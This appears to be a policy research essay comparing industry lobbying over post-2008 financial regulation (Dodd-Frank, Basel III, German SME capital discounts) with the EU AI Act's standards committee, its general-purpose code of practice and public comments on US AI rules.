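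Both studies suggest that public attention to Dodd-Frank did not remove the usual advantages of money and access once agencies began writing the rules. Neither shows how large those advantages would have been without the crisis. Finding out would require comparing similar rules that received different amounts of attention, which is difficult because agencies don't choose what to regulate at random, nor do journalists choose what to cover at random.

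### Attention and influence in other financial laws

Consumer protection is the best example of a lasting gain from the crisis. Voters understand mortgages and credit cards much more easily than proprietary trading, and Dodd-Frank created a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to supervise them. Lisa Kastner, who studied the post-crisis reforms, argues that consumer groups with little money could influence them because the subject had become salient and the groups had allies in government. Even so, car dealers obtained an exemption from the bureau's authority while the bill was in the news. The bureau wrote and enforced detailed rules long after the crisis had left the front pages, which public anger could not have done directly. But it remained vulnerable, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ordered its staff to stop most of their work.

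In Europe, hedge funds were an easy target after the crisis. Cornelia Woll's *Lobbying under Pressure* (2013) examines the resulting law. The Commission proposed to regulate fund managers in April 2009. Much of the industry and the British government objected but could not prevent the directive, though the final version of 2011 differed from the proposal in many ways. Legislators also dropped restrictions on short selling from this directive, then adopted stricter ones separately. Attention seems to have ensured that there would be a law while leaving much of its content open to bargaining.

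A proposed EU tax on financial transactions shows how an industry can regain influence when a dispute outlasts the public's interest. The European Commission proposed the tax in 2011, at 0.1% on trades in shares and bonds and 0.01% on derivatives, but the EU never adopted it. The financial industry was in a weak position at first, but *Business lobbying under salience* (Kastner, 2017) found that it recovered as the effects of the financial crisis faded. Lobbyists circulated scientific evidence, allied with businesses outside finance, and tied their case against the tax to broader social goals. They worked both quietly and in public, so the industry didn't simply wait for voters to lose interest.

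The thesis also has exceptions when public attention is low. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, agrees on international standards for banks. Before the crisis, hardly anyone outside finance followed its work, and critics have often described its 2004 accord, Basel II, as a case of capture. Kevin Young's *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012) examined the lobbying and found that banks had extensive access to the committee but less influence over its decisions than people usually assume. Regulators often rejected what the banks wanted. Like the German officials who designed the plastics levy, they had their own expertise and could refuse even when voters weren't paying attention.

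Some research on finance has probably overstated the industry's power. Macartney, Howarth and James (2020), in *Bank Power and Public Policy since the Financial Crisis*, argue that scholars conflate different forms of financial power and too readily treat an outcome that banks like as proof of undue influence. Commain (2022), in *When Does Finance Win?*, tests influence more carefully. He followed 29 issues in the post-crisis Basel III standards and checked whether changes to the text matched what financial groups had requested and whether lobbying had caused those changes. He found that success usually depended on strong collective action by the industry, but also on circumstances that lobbyists did not control. When those circumstances were missing, lobbying failed, and several strict new requirements survived the industry's opposition.

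### How German banks won by making noise

One of the financial industry's clearest successes contradicts the idea that business has the most influence when the public pays little attention. It concerned rules on capital, the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs a bank's losses. Regulators require banks to hold a minimum amount in proportion to their loans, with riskier loans counting for more. Banks usually want a lower minimum because capital costs them more than borrowed money. In 2010 the Basel Committee agreed to raise the minimum, and the EU then had to turn the agreement into law.

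German banks, with support from other countries, wanted easier treatment for loans to small and medium-sized businesses. *Forging a new Mittelstand compromise* (Keller, 2015) describes how they first quietly lobbied officials with evidence for their case. When this failed, they made the issue public. In Morgan and Ibsen's summary, the banks persuaded other businesses and unions that higher capital requirements would make it harder for small companies to borrow. The *Mittelstand*, Germany's small and medium-sized firms, is popular with politicians of every party, so members of parliament who would gain no votes by defending bank profits could now support the banks' position as a way to protect credit for local employers.

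The resulting law of 2013 contained a discount that the international agreement did not. For loans of up to €1.5 million to small and medium-sized businesses, banks could multiply the risk-weighted value of the loan by 0.7619 before calculating the capital they needed. This number is the old minimum of 8% divided by the new one of 10.5%, which included an extra buffer, so the discount cancelled the increase for these loans. If a bank lent a small manufacturer €1 million at a risk weight of 100%, it would need €105,000 of capital without the discount and €80,000 with it, the same as before the reform.

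Keller (2018), in *Noisy business politics*, concludes that the banks won by raising the issue's salience and widening the conflict, much as Schattschneider advised the weaker side to do, rather than through capture or quiet politics among financial experts. She thinks this is most likely to work if the campaign frames the issue in a way that people accept as legitimate, because opponents then find it harder to mobilise. In this case, anyone who wanted safer banks would have had to argue publicly against credit for small companies.

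The case is strong evidence of influence, because quiet lobbying had already failed and the later change matched a specific request. It also comes close to refuting Culpepper's claim as a general rule. In his defence, the banks could win publicly only by gaining allies and asking for something that benefited those allies too, so they were no longer deciding the rule alone. The case can't show how often such campaigns succeed, since Keller chose it as a remarkable success. It is also unclear whether small businesses benefited. In 2016 the European Banking Authority reported no evidence that the discount had increased lending to them, but the EU extended the discount to larger loans three years later.

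### The Basel III endgame

American banks used a similar argument on a larger scale. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators proposed the last part of Basel III, known as the endgame. The regulators said the recent failures of three sizeable banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, showed the need for stricter rules. The proposal was hundreds of pages long and would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16% for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, and by 19% for the eight largest, according to American Banker's *Banks' fight against capital rules reaches Sunday Night Football*.

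The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, started a campaign called "Stop Basel Endgame". American Banker reported that it bought online advertisements, as well as print and radio ones in Washington and other selected markets. Center Forward, a non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors, paid for a commercial during a football game that nearly 20 million people watched. The commercial showed unhappy people at work and looking at the price of milk, and said that the Federal Reserve's "unnecessary capital rules" would raise the cost of everything. Aaron Klein, a former Treasury official who saw it at home, told American Banker he had never known anyone to pay to reach ordinary football viewers about a technical rule from Basel.

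TIME's *How Big Banks, Ranchers, and Unions Found a Common Foe* described an unusual coalition of banks and other groups against the proposal, and Risk.net's *Sunday night football and the Basel III endgame* reported that it included housing organisations and the NAACP, a civil rights group. The Federal Reserve retreated in September 2024. In Axios' *Behind Wall Street's big win with regulators* (2024), Jeremy Kress, a law professor and former Federal Reserve lawyer, called the new plan "a nearly complete surrender to the banking industry".

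The requirements then became even more favorable to the banks. The figures below come from American Banker for 2023, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) for 2024, and ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) for the latest version. They cover slightly different groups of banks, so only the overall direction of change is comparable.

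| Plan | Estimated change in capital requirements |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | 16% increase for banks with at least $100 billion in assets |
| September 2024 | 9% increase for the largest, globally important banks |
| March 2026 | 4.8% cut for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next group and 7.8% for smaller banks |

The evidence that the advertisements caused all of this is weaker than in the German case. Banks were also threatening to sue, and two of the Federal Reserve board's six members had voted against the 2023 proposal. There is also no good evidence that football viewers came to care about bank capital. If the commercial worked, it may have done so by convincing politicians that voters might blame them for higher prices.

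The last step owed more to the election of President Trump. His appointee Michelle Bowman led the new effort, and the board voted six to one to put the March proposals out for comment. Michael Barr, who had led the stricter plan under President Biden, dissented. Both sides then became quieter. Bowman had told banks to be measured in their comments, according to Miami Herald's *US banks to make final push on capital rule changes*, and one industry group that had identified nearly 100 problems planned to raise only a few dozen. The banks still asked regulators to lower requirements on trading and remove a charge on unused credit card lines, the kinds of details that Culpepper would expect them to win. Analysts and lobbyists said in American Banker's *Banks 'fairly, but not totally' satisfied with Basel rule* that regulators had already accepted most of the industry's concerns. On 1 December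 2026, Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Bowman expected a final vote by the end of the year.

People disagree about whether the looser rules will harm the public. Bowman argues that excessive requirements restricted lending and pushed business towards less closely supervised companies. Barr thinks the changes will make banks less resilient. Part of the confusion arises because the 2023 proposal combined international methods for measuring risk with an increase in total capital. Cecchetti, Kress and Schoenholtz (2025), in *Basel Endgame*, point out that the United States could have adopted the methods without the increase, and decided separately whether banks needed more capital. They favour both steps. By combining them, regulators gave banks that disliked the increase a reason to attack the technical standard as well. A similar problem could arise if an AI bill combined a generally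 accepted reporting format with a much more controversial limit on training.

### How AI differs from finance

Like AI, finance has detailed rules and firms that hold much of the relevant knowledge, which are the features that matter most for quiet politics. Some differences between the two fields should make AI companies more influential than banks, and others should make them less influential.

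| | Finance | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring harm | Banks report losses, and capital ratios allow comparisons between drafts | No agreed measure of how much a test or reporting duty reduces risk |
| Supervisors | Thousands of staff, examiners based at the largest banks, and broad powers | Strong EU powers but a small team; the US government relies largely on voluntary access |
| Firms | More than 4,000 US banks, with a few giants | A handful of leading developers |
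| Organised opponents | Few specialists in bank rules before the 2008 crisis | Well-funded safety groups already active |
| A defining crisis | Bank failures and rescues in 2008 | None on a comparable scale |

The difference in measurement is probably the one that helps AI companies most. A reporter who could not explain how regulators weigh the risk of a derivative could still write that one proposal raised capital requirements by 16% and another cut them by 4.8%. Opponents could use those numbers to see which side was winning. If an AI regulator let developers examine 1% of a model's activity for incidents instead of 5%, nobody could say with much confidence how many warnings the smaller sample would miss. The public would have to rely on experts to judge whether the change mattered, and many of the best-informed would work for the developers.

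AI regulators also have less data and expertise than bank supervisors. Bank supervisors have spent decades collecting data from the companies they oversee, and Young's findings suggest that this kind of expertise helps them resist lobbying even when the public is paying little attention. The EU's AI Office has been able to use its enforcement powers only since August 2026. But more staff and knowledge would not be enough, because even a highly competent AI agency could reverse a testing rule after an election. The Federal Reserve proposed a large increase in capital requirements in 2023, then proposed a cut in 2026 because new leaders had decided to use the same expertise for a different purpose.

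The small number of AI developers could help either the industry or its regulators. A few companies can agree on a common position more easily than thousands of banks can, and each has a lot to gain from a favourable rule. But a regulator can also compare a few companies closely and play them off against each other. Krawiec, however, found unity among banks and hedge funds, which is a reason not to expect too much from rivalry between developers.

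Industry's critics are better prepared in AI safety than they were in finance. Consumer groups and unions had to learn about derivatives after the crisis, and Europeans did not create Finance Watch, a group meant to counter the financial lobby, until 2011. AI safety groups already have people who can read a draft test protocol and object to it. Some have worked for the developers, like the former finance professionals in Occupy the SEC. But they still need access to the drafts. Occupy the SEC could write 325 pages on the Volcker Rule because the agencies had published it for comment, whereas outside experts cannot read a confidential testing agreement.

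Finance also had a crisis that almost everyone had heard of and that cost many people money. AI has had no such crisis, so its rules have so far depended on warnings about what might happen and on worries about issues like jobs and electricity bills. A major accident could change that quickly. It might lead Congress to pass a statute within a year or two, as the banking crisis did, and show which loophole had mattered, as JPMorgan's trading losses did. But agencies took more than three years to finish the Volcker Rule, and the United States is still completing bank standards whose core dates from 2010. If AI rules took even half as long, companies might replace the models involved in the accident several times before agencies settled on a test for them.

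Developers could also do what the German banks did, by arguing that a stricter testing rule would delay new medicines or drive small start-ups out of business, and by asking those start-ups to make the argument for them. They would not need to persuade voters that a weaker rule was good for AI companies. The argument could be true, as the claim about small-business credit could have been, and safety groups would find it hard to answer without an estimate of how much risk the test would prevent.

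## Who writes Europe's AI standards and code of practice

JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, does not publish a list of its members, and outsiders can read its drafts only near the end of the process. By contrast, the American agencies that wrote the Volcker Rule published logs of their meetings and asked for comments on their draft. Companies hold more of JTC 21's known seats than any other group, as the quiet politics thesis predicts, but the large technology companies lost the best-documented dispute over a standard's content. For the most capable AI systems, the code of practice for general-purpose models matters more than the standards. Its drafting was more open, though developers had meetings with the drafters that were closed to other participants.

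### How a standard gets its legal force

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in education, workplaces or critical infrastructure, are often vague. For example, a developer must reduce the risks of such a system to an "acceptable" level, but the Act doesn't define that level. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. Soon after the Commission proposed the Act, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) argued that the real rule-making would probably happen in the standards, because following them would be cheaper and safer for companies than finding their own way to comply.

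CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies behind JTC 21, are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France and DIN in Germany. They set up the committee in June 2021. The European Commission formally requested standards in May 2023 and revised the request in 2025. The table shows the usual stages, as the Commission described them in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Some details of the votes come from Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), which draws partly on Gornet's participation in the committee's work.

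| Stage | Who acts | What outsiders can see or do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission, after consulting groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment | Read the published request |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups, with Commission officials observing | Very little, unless they join through a national body |
| Public enquiry | National bodies, which collect comments and vote | Read the draft and comment through a national body |
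| Formal vote | National bodies, with votes weighted by country | Nothing directly |
| Assessment | The Commission, which checks the standard against the Act | Nothing directly |
| Citation in the EU's Official Journal | The Commission | Ask for free access to the standard |
| Objection | A member state or the European Parliament | Ask either of them to object |

Citation makes the committee powerful, because the presumption of compliance takes effect only once a standard is cited. A member state or the Parliament can still object under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

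The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest requires free access to them. Standards bodies sell copies to pay for their work, and *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the international bodies ISO and IEC responded to the 2024 ruling with a legal challenge. The ruling covers only finished standards. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect, so the public has no comparable right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. Apart from the public enquiry, people therefore have a right to read a rule only after the committee has finished writing it. By the time of the enquiry, the experts may already have spent years agreeing on the text that a comment seeks to change.

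### Who has the seats

The best-known attempt to find out who sits on JTC 21 is *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, and it concluded that big technology companies were writing their own rules. It searched LinkedIn and other online material for people who said they were involved in the committee, or whom others had described as members. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9%, from civil society.

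More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. The researchers found only one representative each for most of the European companies, but four each for Microsoft and IBM.

The group acknowledges that its list is incomplete but sees no reason to think it is biased. Consultants who sell advice on standards may be overrepresented, however, because they have more to gain from advertising their membership than most other members do. It is also debatable whether to count all the consultants with the companies, because they don't have to disclose their clients. Company employees alone made up 38% of the list.

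Two other counts used different methods.

| Count | People covered | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | 143 people across JTC 21 | Online profiles and posts | 55% companies and consultancies, 9% civil society |
| Gornet | 218 people in one working group | The official member list, with employers looked up online | About three quarters private, including almost a third from multinational companies |
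| JTC 21 questionnaire of March 2025, cited by the European Commission | Experts in the working groups | Experts' own answers | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

The results look contradictory mainly because the counts sort people differently. Gornet's private group includes almost everyone outside government and universities, so a consumer organisation counts as private. The majority in the questionnaire includes "independents", who could be freelance consultants, and the Commission did not say how many experts had answered. Two months before the questionnaire, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The committee's membership probably did not change that much in two months. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives a newer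 figure of over 1,000 contributing experts, but that includes people in national standards bodies.

The Commission defends industry's large share by saying that standards are highly technical, that companies are their main users, and that more civil society experts take part than in standards for other product safety laws. CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to inform the public, with a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness that has about 500 subscribers.

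Seats in the national bodies may matter more, because those bodies cast the votes. The groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment can join JTC 21's discussions but can't vote. Corporate interests held 56% of the seats on the French AI committee, 50% on the British one and 58% on the Dutch one, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

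A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". A head of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed, so employing one doesn't let a company dictate the country's vote. But the head can choose how firmly to argue for that position.

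### From seats to content

For *A peek into European standards making for AI*, Gornet and Herman (2024) interviewed 16 of the committee's experts, including academics, consumer representatives, public officials and employees of large and small companies. The interviews, which Gornet's thesis describes in more detail, suggest that many of the committee's listed members don't write the standards. One expert estimated that only about fifteen people were active across all the working groups. Many others follow the work to report to their employers.

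A single consumer advocate who attends every meeting could therefore matter more than several silent employees of a large company. But regular attendance takes time and money. Large companies can send teams of employees who do this work as part of their jobs, while academics often struggle to pay for travel. One expert who runs a small company spent about 300 hours a year on a single working group. Active members can also recruit allies, and one reported bringing in about fifteen people.

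JTC 21 decides by consensus, which has no exact definition. Experts told Gornet that it requires the agreement of roughly two thirds of the countries and no strong, well-argued opposition. A company can therefore stop a proposal by persuading a few delegations to object and giving them good arguments. Civil society experts use the same tactics, often in alliance with academics and small firms. Much of the bargaining happens before the formal meetings or during coffee breaks, so even the minutes would leave out much of it.

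Some participants say openly what they hope to gain. The owner of the small company said that if a standard defines a technical concept the way the company does, it can tell customers that its product does exactly what the standard describes. This is evidence that participants have a motive to influence the text, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

The clearest record of a dispute over content concerns quality management, meaning the internal procedures a developer uses to make sure its systems comply with the law. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that big technology companies had pushed hard for JTC 21 to use an existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001. The companies had some advantages. Agreements between the European and international bodies generally give priority to international standards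 that meet European needs. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. Groups representing consumers and workers had no automatic right to take part at ISO and IEC, where companies are even more dominant.

The companies lost because the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, deals with risks to the organisation that uses it, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. A recruitment program that unfairly rejects applicants from an ethnic minority could seriously harm them even if it poses little risk to the company's profits. JTC 21 agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management. The committee's own draft had reached public enquiry by October 2025, according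 to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026).

As with the German plastics levy, expert officials refused what an industry wanted. The account of what the companies wanted comes from an anonymous expert quoted by a campaign group, which weakens the evidence. The companies may also have gained from the dispute, which delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of the group's interviewees suspected that large companies deliberately caused such delays to keep the work at the international level.

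The Commission also helped to save the AI trustworthiness framework, a standard meant to cover all the requirements in its request. One of Gornet's interviewees recalled that industry opposed the framework at first and that it went ahead with the Commission's support. However, the experts then agreed to fill it with "high-level requirements", which recommend good practices but don't specify how strict a threshold should be.

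Vague requirements may suit large companies. The same interviewee said these companies shared an interest in having no standards or empty ones. But the vagueness may have other causes. AI changes quickly, while a standard can take three years to write. Many engineers doubt that anyone can standardise ethics, and some legal experts think that only a democratic process should settle questions about fundamental rights. Outsiders cannot check how much of the vagueness came from companies, because CEN and CENELEC do not allow members to share working documents and, under their code of conduct, participants are not supposed to reveal who said what.

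### The fast track

JTC 21 missed the 30 April 2025 deadline for the standards. That October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards also allowed standards that pass the vote at the enquiry stage to be published without a separate formal vote.

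The new drafting group further reduced the already small number of writers. That probably favours large companies, which can afford to keep people active, but it could also help consumer and trade union representatives, who take part in several working groups. Skipping the formal vote removes the national bodies' last chance to reject a text. It matters less to the general public, who can comment earlier, during the enquiry.

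The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the standards were late. A slow committee can therefore benefit the companies that a law regulates, whether or not any of them tried to slow it down. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it had not cited any standard for the AI Act, so none yet had legal effect.

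### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its objections to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It also asked for rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

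The European Commission replied that it had no documents showing who employed the experts, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each one. So the Commission, which supervises the committee, cannot tell from the official list which experts work for companies that the standards will affect. The Commission also said that releasing the committee's papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude AI developers whose knowledge the committee needs.

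The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more explanation. Her office's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026) noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest in reading finished standards also extended to agendas, minutes and participant lists.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision of 25 November 2026, which found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open, and made a series of non-binding suggestions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development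 of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised this request two days later. The decision doesn't settle whether companies have too much influence over the standards, because the inquiry was about the Commission's conduct.

Technical subjects can be handled more openly than this. In autumn 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems and accepted public comments on the text until 7 November, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

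### The code of practice

The standards the Commission has requested cover high-risk systems, not general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. For these models, the AI Act relies on the code of practice, whose safety and security chapter applies to the most capable ones. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, wrote the code in four working groups. In JTC 21, by contrast, an employee of a regulated company can edit a draft.

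Many more people could also follow the work. The Commission received 430 submissions before drafting began, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. More than 1,000 eventually contributed. The Commission published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025.

The participants did not have equal access, however. Developers met the chairs in separate workshops, while most other participants attended large online meetings and sent written comments. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that developers would do most of the work in these workshops. Separate meetings make sense because a developer may not want to discuss its security weaknesses in front of hundreds of people. But nobody from a university or campaign group is there to disagree when a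 developer says that a test is impractical, so the chairs would need enough expertise to judge the claim themselves.

The list of risks changed noticeably between drafts. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers would have to assess. By the third, the drafters had moved it to a list of additional risks that developers might consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the drafters were narrowing a law that legislators had already agreed. The final version names four risks that every company signing the safety chapter must assess:

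- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

It also tells companies to look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the legislators recovered some of what they had lost.

A shorter list suited developers, who had complained that the drafts went beyond the Act. But many AI safety researchers also wanted the code to focus on catastrophic risks, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups. Outsiders can compare the drafts, but they can't trace most changes to the people who asked for them. The shorter list is therefore weak evidence of industry influence, since it may reflect the influence of safety experts instead, or of both groups.

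The rules on outside testing are better evidence that industry's influence had limits. Developers and their trade associations objected to compulsory testing by outsiders, but the final code generally requires it for the most capable models. A developer can avoid it if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. These exceptions could be large, because the developer is the first to judge whether its model qualifies.

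Developers must normally send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model, but in some cases they can send the full report up to 15 working days later. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, complained that the office would receive important information only after a model was on the market.

The companies that signed the code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The signatures don't establish whether the code is weak, because companies may sign even a demanding code if that is the simplest way to show they comply with the law. Meta's refusal suggests that at least one large developer thought the commitments would be burdensome.

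After the first draft, Bengio and fellow chair Nuria Oliver defended the code as a way to make developers follow some basic rules and reduce risks they were "uniquely placed to address". An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code was "standards-light" and driven by companies. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a code can impose real duties and still depend heavily on what developers say is feasible.

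The dispute over discrimination shows that publishing a draft can let informed people object to a change even when few voters are paying attention. The members of parliament who protested had negotiated the AI Act, so they could compare the March draft with the law. If a JTC 21 working group had made a similar change, the members might not have learned of it until the public enquiry.

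## Who comments on AI rules, and what comments change

Notice and comment gives outsiders much of the information that JTC 21 withholds. The draft, the comments and the final rule are usually public, so researchers can compare what people asked for with what changed. Research on other subjects suggests that comments from businesses often have more influence than other comments, though most comments change little. In AI, researchers have mainly studied who comments and what evidence they supply. Companies send a minority of the comments and cite less evidence than universities and campaign groups do. These findings don't show who has influence, because many AI dockets never led to a binding rule.

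### What comments change in other fields

Political scientists at first found little sign of a business advantage, in studies from 1998 and 2002 cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). The best-known challenge came from Yackee and Yackee (2006), who analysed more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and that this influence grew as their share of commenters rose. This fits the quiet politics thesis, since a rule that only companies have noticed will draw mostly business comments. But companies may also comment most heavily on rules where they have the best arguments.

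Attention from Congress seems to reduce the advantage, according to *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee 2006), which analyzed 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups. Krawiec cited this finding in her study of the Volcker Rule. The finding is about legislators' attention, which can be high even when public salience is low.

Agencies often discuss a comment without acting on it. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Tran and colleagues report that Love found agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Agencies do this because a court can overturn a rule if the agency ignored important objections. Love's result weakens any evidence of influence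 that relies on citations, including the finding that the SEC cited well-connected organisations more often in its Dodd-Frank rules. Kinnard (2026) also used citations to measure response when it found that the SEC responded more to the quality of comments from members of Congress than to the members' power, so its result is weakened too.

Even when an agency makes a change that someone requested, it might have made the change anyway. In data described in the Yale Journal on Regulation, covering hundreds of pairs of proposed and final rules, only about a third of the proposed obligations stayed the same. On these figures, if a company picked ten obligations at random and asked the agency to alter them all, six or seven would change even if no official read the request.

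The type of request also matters. *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests for a different policy succeeded significantly less often. The paper calls these rules highly salient, but a rule can cost companies a lot without voters noticing it.

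### Mass comment campaigns

Campaign groups often respond to an industry's detailed letters with thousands of short ones, as they did on the Volcker Rule. Tran and colleagues cite a 2022 study of such campaigns by Steven Balla and colleagues as evidence that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules. Form letters show officials that many people care, but they seldom give officials a reason they could defend in court. Respondents to a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

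Campaigns may work better through elected politicians. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission loosened its limits on media ownership after receiving more than a million comments, nearly all of them opposed. Congress then set a stricter limit on national television ownership than the commission had chosen. *Policy Influence* proposes studying this route by identifying coalitions that lobbied on the same side, checking whether each got the outcome it wanted, and asking whether public pressure affected officials directly or through the politicians who oversee them. A coalition's make-up may matter as well as its size. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies were especially likely to change rules for coalitions of diverse organisations.

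Ordinary people may also be better at stopping a provision than at improving one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* summarises a study that compared commenters' positions with what the SEC did about each question it had asked. Small investors' views matched the outcome about seven percentage points more closely where the SEC dropped a provision, and slightly less closely where it adopted one. The researchers suggest that an agency under pressure often finds it easier to abandon a provision than to rewrite it. This resembles Leicht's point that noisy coalitions are good at blocking things. The finding is discouraging for people who want a stricter AI test, because they need the agency to write something new.

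### Who takes part in AI consultations

Companies do not submit most of the comments in AI dockets. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked for views on AI models whose weights anyone can download. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted 326 responses, including 241 from individuals, 30 from firms, 9 from business associations, and 42 from non-profits, universities and other research organisations. Individuals did not necessarily oppose industry, since the anonymous ones strongly favoured open models, as some developers do. Aaronson and Moreno saw little sign that officials had responded to the public's comments.

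A more specialised consultation was also fairly balanced. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report on the most capable models, drew more than 60 responses to its draft. Industry, academia and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them.

These counts go against the expectation that the more technical the work is, the more companies will outnumber everyone else. The difference from standards committees may be because commenting takes less time. A university researcher can write a letter in a day or two, whereas work on a JTC 21 standard can take hundreds of hours a year.

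### What evidence AI commenters supply

Tran and colleagues examined the evidence in comments, not just the number of comments. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model". From 208 results, they kept 40 dockets at 10 agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

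The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were under two pages long, about 80% of them from individuals and most of the rest form letters. They also removed duplicates, supplementary attachments and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments. Businesses wrote 709 of these, more than any other group, but individuals appear to have written most of the comments if short letters are counted. The main model of evidence types lists only 26 of the original 40 dockets, so the other 14 apparently contributed no comments to it.

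The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. They checked its output against 101 comments they had annotated by hand. About four in five of the citations the model extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of those the researchers had marked. These errors would distort a comparison between groups only if the model did worse on some groups' comments than on others'. The researchers then sorted 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, with websites making up just over half.

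A regression model for counts was used to compare the groups, holding comment length constant and allowing for similarities between comments from the same organisation or in the same docket. A business comment of typical length cites about 4.0 sources. Multiplying that figure by another group's ratio gives the expected number for that group.

| Commenter | Ratio to business | Expected citations at typical length |
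|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The differences among the top four groups could be due to chance, but all four cite significantly more evidence than businesses do. By the model's estimates, a comment twice as long as another has about 2.4 times as many citations.

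Groups tend to cite the kind of source they know best. Universities cite research articles about eight times as often as businesses do (7.84 in the paper's text, 8.16 in its chart). Civil society organisations cite every kind of source at least twice as often as businesses. Trade associations cite legal sources 3.3 times as often as businesses and government resources 2.3 times as often, but don't cite significantly more research.

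Industry looks better prepared in the figures for trade associations than in those for individual companies. A company can send a general letter under its own name and leave the legal argument to its association, so a comparison of only individual companies with campaign groups misses part of industry's effort.

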